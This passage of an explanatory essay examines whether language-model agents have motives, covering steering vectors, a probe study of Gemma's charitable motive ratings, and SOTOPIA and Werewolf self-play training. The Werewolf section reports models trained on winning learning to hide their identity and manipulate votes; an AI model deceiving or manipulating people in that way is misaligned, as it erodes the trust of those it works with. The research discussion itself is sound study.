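If v were (3, 4) and w were (5, 0), the dot products v·w and w·w would be 15 and 25. We would then subtract 15/25 = 0.6 times w, or (3, 0), from v, which leaves (0, 4). In the models, the two vectors overlapped, but each had a remainder after the overlap was subtracted. The unprompted remainder made answers more varied, while the prompted remainder made the model follow instructions more closely, even in unrelated tasks such as translation.

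When a researcher tells an agent to value power, part of the effect is stronger obedience. In any experiment that assigns motives by prompt, the agent may therefore also follow its other instructions more closely. The unprompted vector is better evidence of something already in the model, but it is weak evidence of a motive. It separates answers that express power from answers that don't, and an answer can express power because the user asked how to win an election.

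### Reading motives in others

A model's reports about motives may also be too flattering. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) had Gemma 4 12B rate the motives of a doctor who reports a colleague for fraudulent billing. They compared each rating with the output of a probe, a simple formula trained to detect a motive from the model's activations. On their scale, 1 is the level for texts that state the motive outright and 0 is the level for texts that state its opposite. The table gives the results when the doctor went to the authorities.

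| Motive | Probe | Model's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Intent to harm the colleague | 0.16 | 0.01 |

The model credited the doctor with far more duty and concern than the probes detected. It rated self-interest and harm low, and the probes found little of either, so its ratings don't seem to have concealed a more negative view. Four recent Claude models gave similarly charitable ratings overall, although the researchers couldn't examine their internals.

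When asked to complete a sentence about a similar case, Gemma named a hostile motive in at most 1 per cent of answers, compared with 8.5 to 16.3 per cent for people. When the researchers added a sentence about a grudge, Gemma's rate rose to 55 to 93 per cent. The model can evidently produce hostile motives, but it rarely does so unless the text supplies a reason.

Some gaps between the probe and the model's ratings may come from an insensitive probe. When the story made the doctor and the colleague rivals for a job, the model's rating of self-interest rose by 0.50 but the probe's reading rose by only 0.03. The experiment also concerned someone else's motives, but if a model overstates a stranger's concern for others, we should be careful when it reports the same motive in itself. Reading others' motives charitably could also make an agent cooperate more without any affiliation motive, because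 it would expect its partner to behave better.

### Warmth from training

Training could give a model a warm manner that it brings to every task. In *One Model, All Roles*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, by having it play both sides of *SOTOPIA* conversations, in which the characters' goals often conflict. After each conversation, GPT-5 scored both characters on the seven *SOTOPIA* scales, and the training made the model more likely to repeat choices that led to higher totals.

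The trained model sought compromise more than the original, expressed more empathy and looked harder for solutions that suited both sides. None of these behaviours had its own score in training. In one conversation, a character who wanted fried chicken offered to go to a salad bar the next day with a friend who was trying to eat healthily.

The behaviours were new, but the reward already contained an incentive for them. The total included up to 10 points for reaching the goal and between −5 and 5 for the relationship. Suppose a stubborn character gets 9 for the goal and −3 for the relationship, while one that compromises gets 7 and 3. The totals are 6 and 10, so compromise is the better choice even for a model that is learning only to raise its own score.

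Another small model learned different skills when it was trained on the game Werewolf, where the reward depended mainly on which side won. Werewolves that survived to the end had hidden their identity in 59 per cent of cases, compared with 35 per cent for those eliminated earlier, and had manipulated votes in 43 per cent, compared with 26 per cent. The survivors also supported their teammates somewhat more. The werewolves' win rate rose from about 55 to 72 per cent. The two experiments suggest that a model learns whichever social behaviour its training rewards, whether warmth or deceit.

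Jiang and colleagues also had to stop the models from getting reward for poor messages, such as repeated game instructions or mixtures of languages. They did not have the model trained on *SOTOPIA* play Werewolf. If it had stayed candid and friendly there even when that made it lose, we would have better grounds for calling its warmth a disposition.

### Whether a motive needs a reward

McClelland's motives concern what a person finds rewarding, but an agent that reaches a friendly agreement may get nothing from it. The rewards that shaped Jiang's model ended with its training, so it receives none for a later compromise. On this view, an agent can act as if it valued good relations, but calling that an affiliation motive mistakes a trained behaviour for a desire.

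Nahum and colleagues avoid this problem by defining motivation in terms of what a model does, and they make no claim about inner experience. Psychologists also infer people's motives from stories and behaviour, since nobody can observe enjoyment directly. If a score from one set of tasks predicts what an agent will choose in another, the score is useful whether or not the agent enjoys anything. That justifies using the word "motivation" when predicting behaviour, but it doesn't tell us whether anything matters to the agent.

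A functional motive still has to predict something that the task and the prompt don't. Suppose the task explains 60 per cent of the variation in how much agents concede, and adding their prompts raises this to 70. If adding each agent's record in other tasks raises it to 80, a motive may explain the extra 10 points, but if the figure stays at 70, attributing a motive to the agents adds nothing to the explanation. None of these studies made that comparison for achievement, affiliation or power.

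A motive also differs from a habit because it concerns an outcome, which an agent can reach in different ways. An agent that wants good relations should stop complimenting a partner who finds compliments irritating, while an agent that compliments people out of habit will continue. The models' repeated reassurance in *HEART* looks like a habit. GPT-5.4's change of approach with a difficult seeker looks more like pursuing an outcome, but that outcome came from its role as a supporter.
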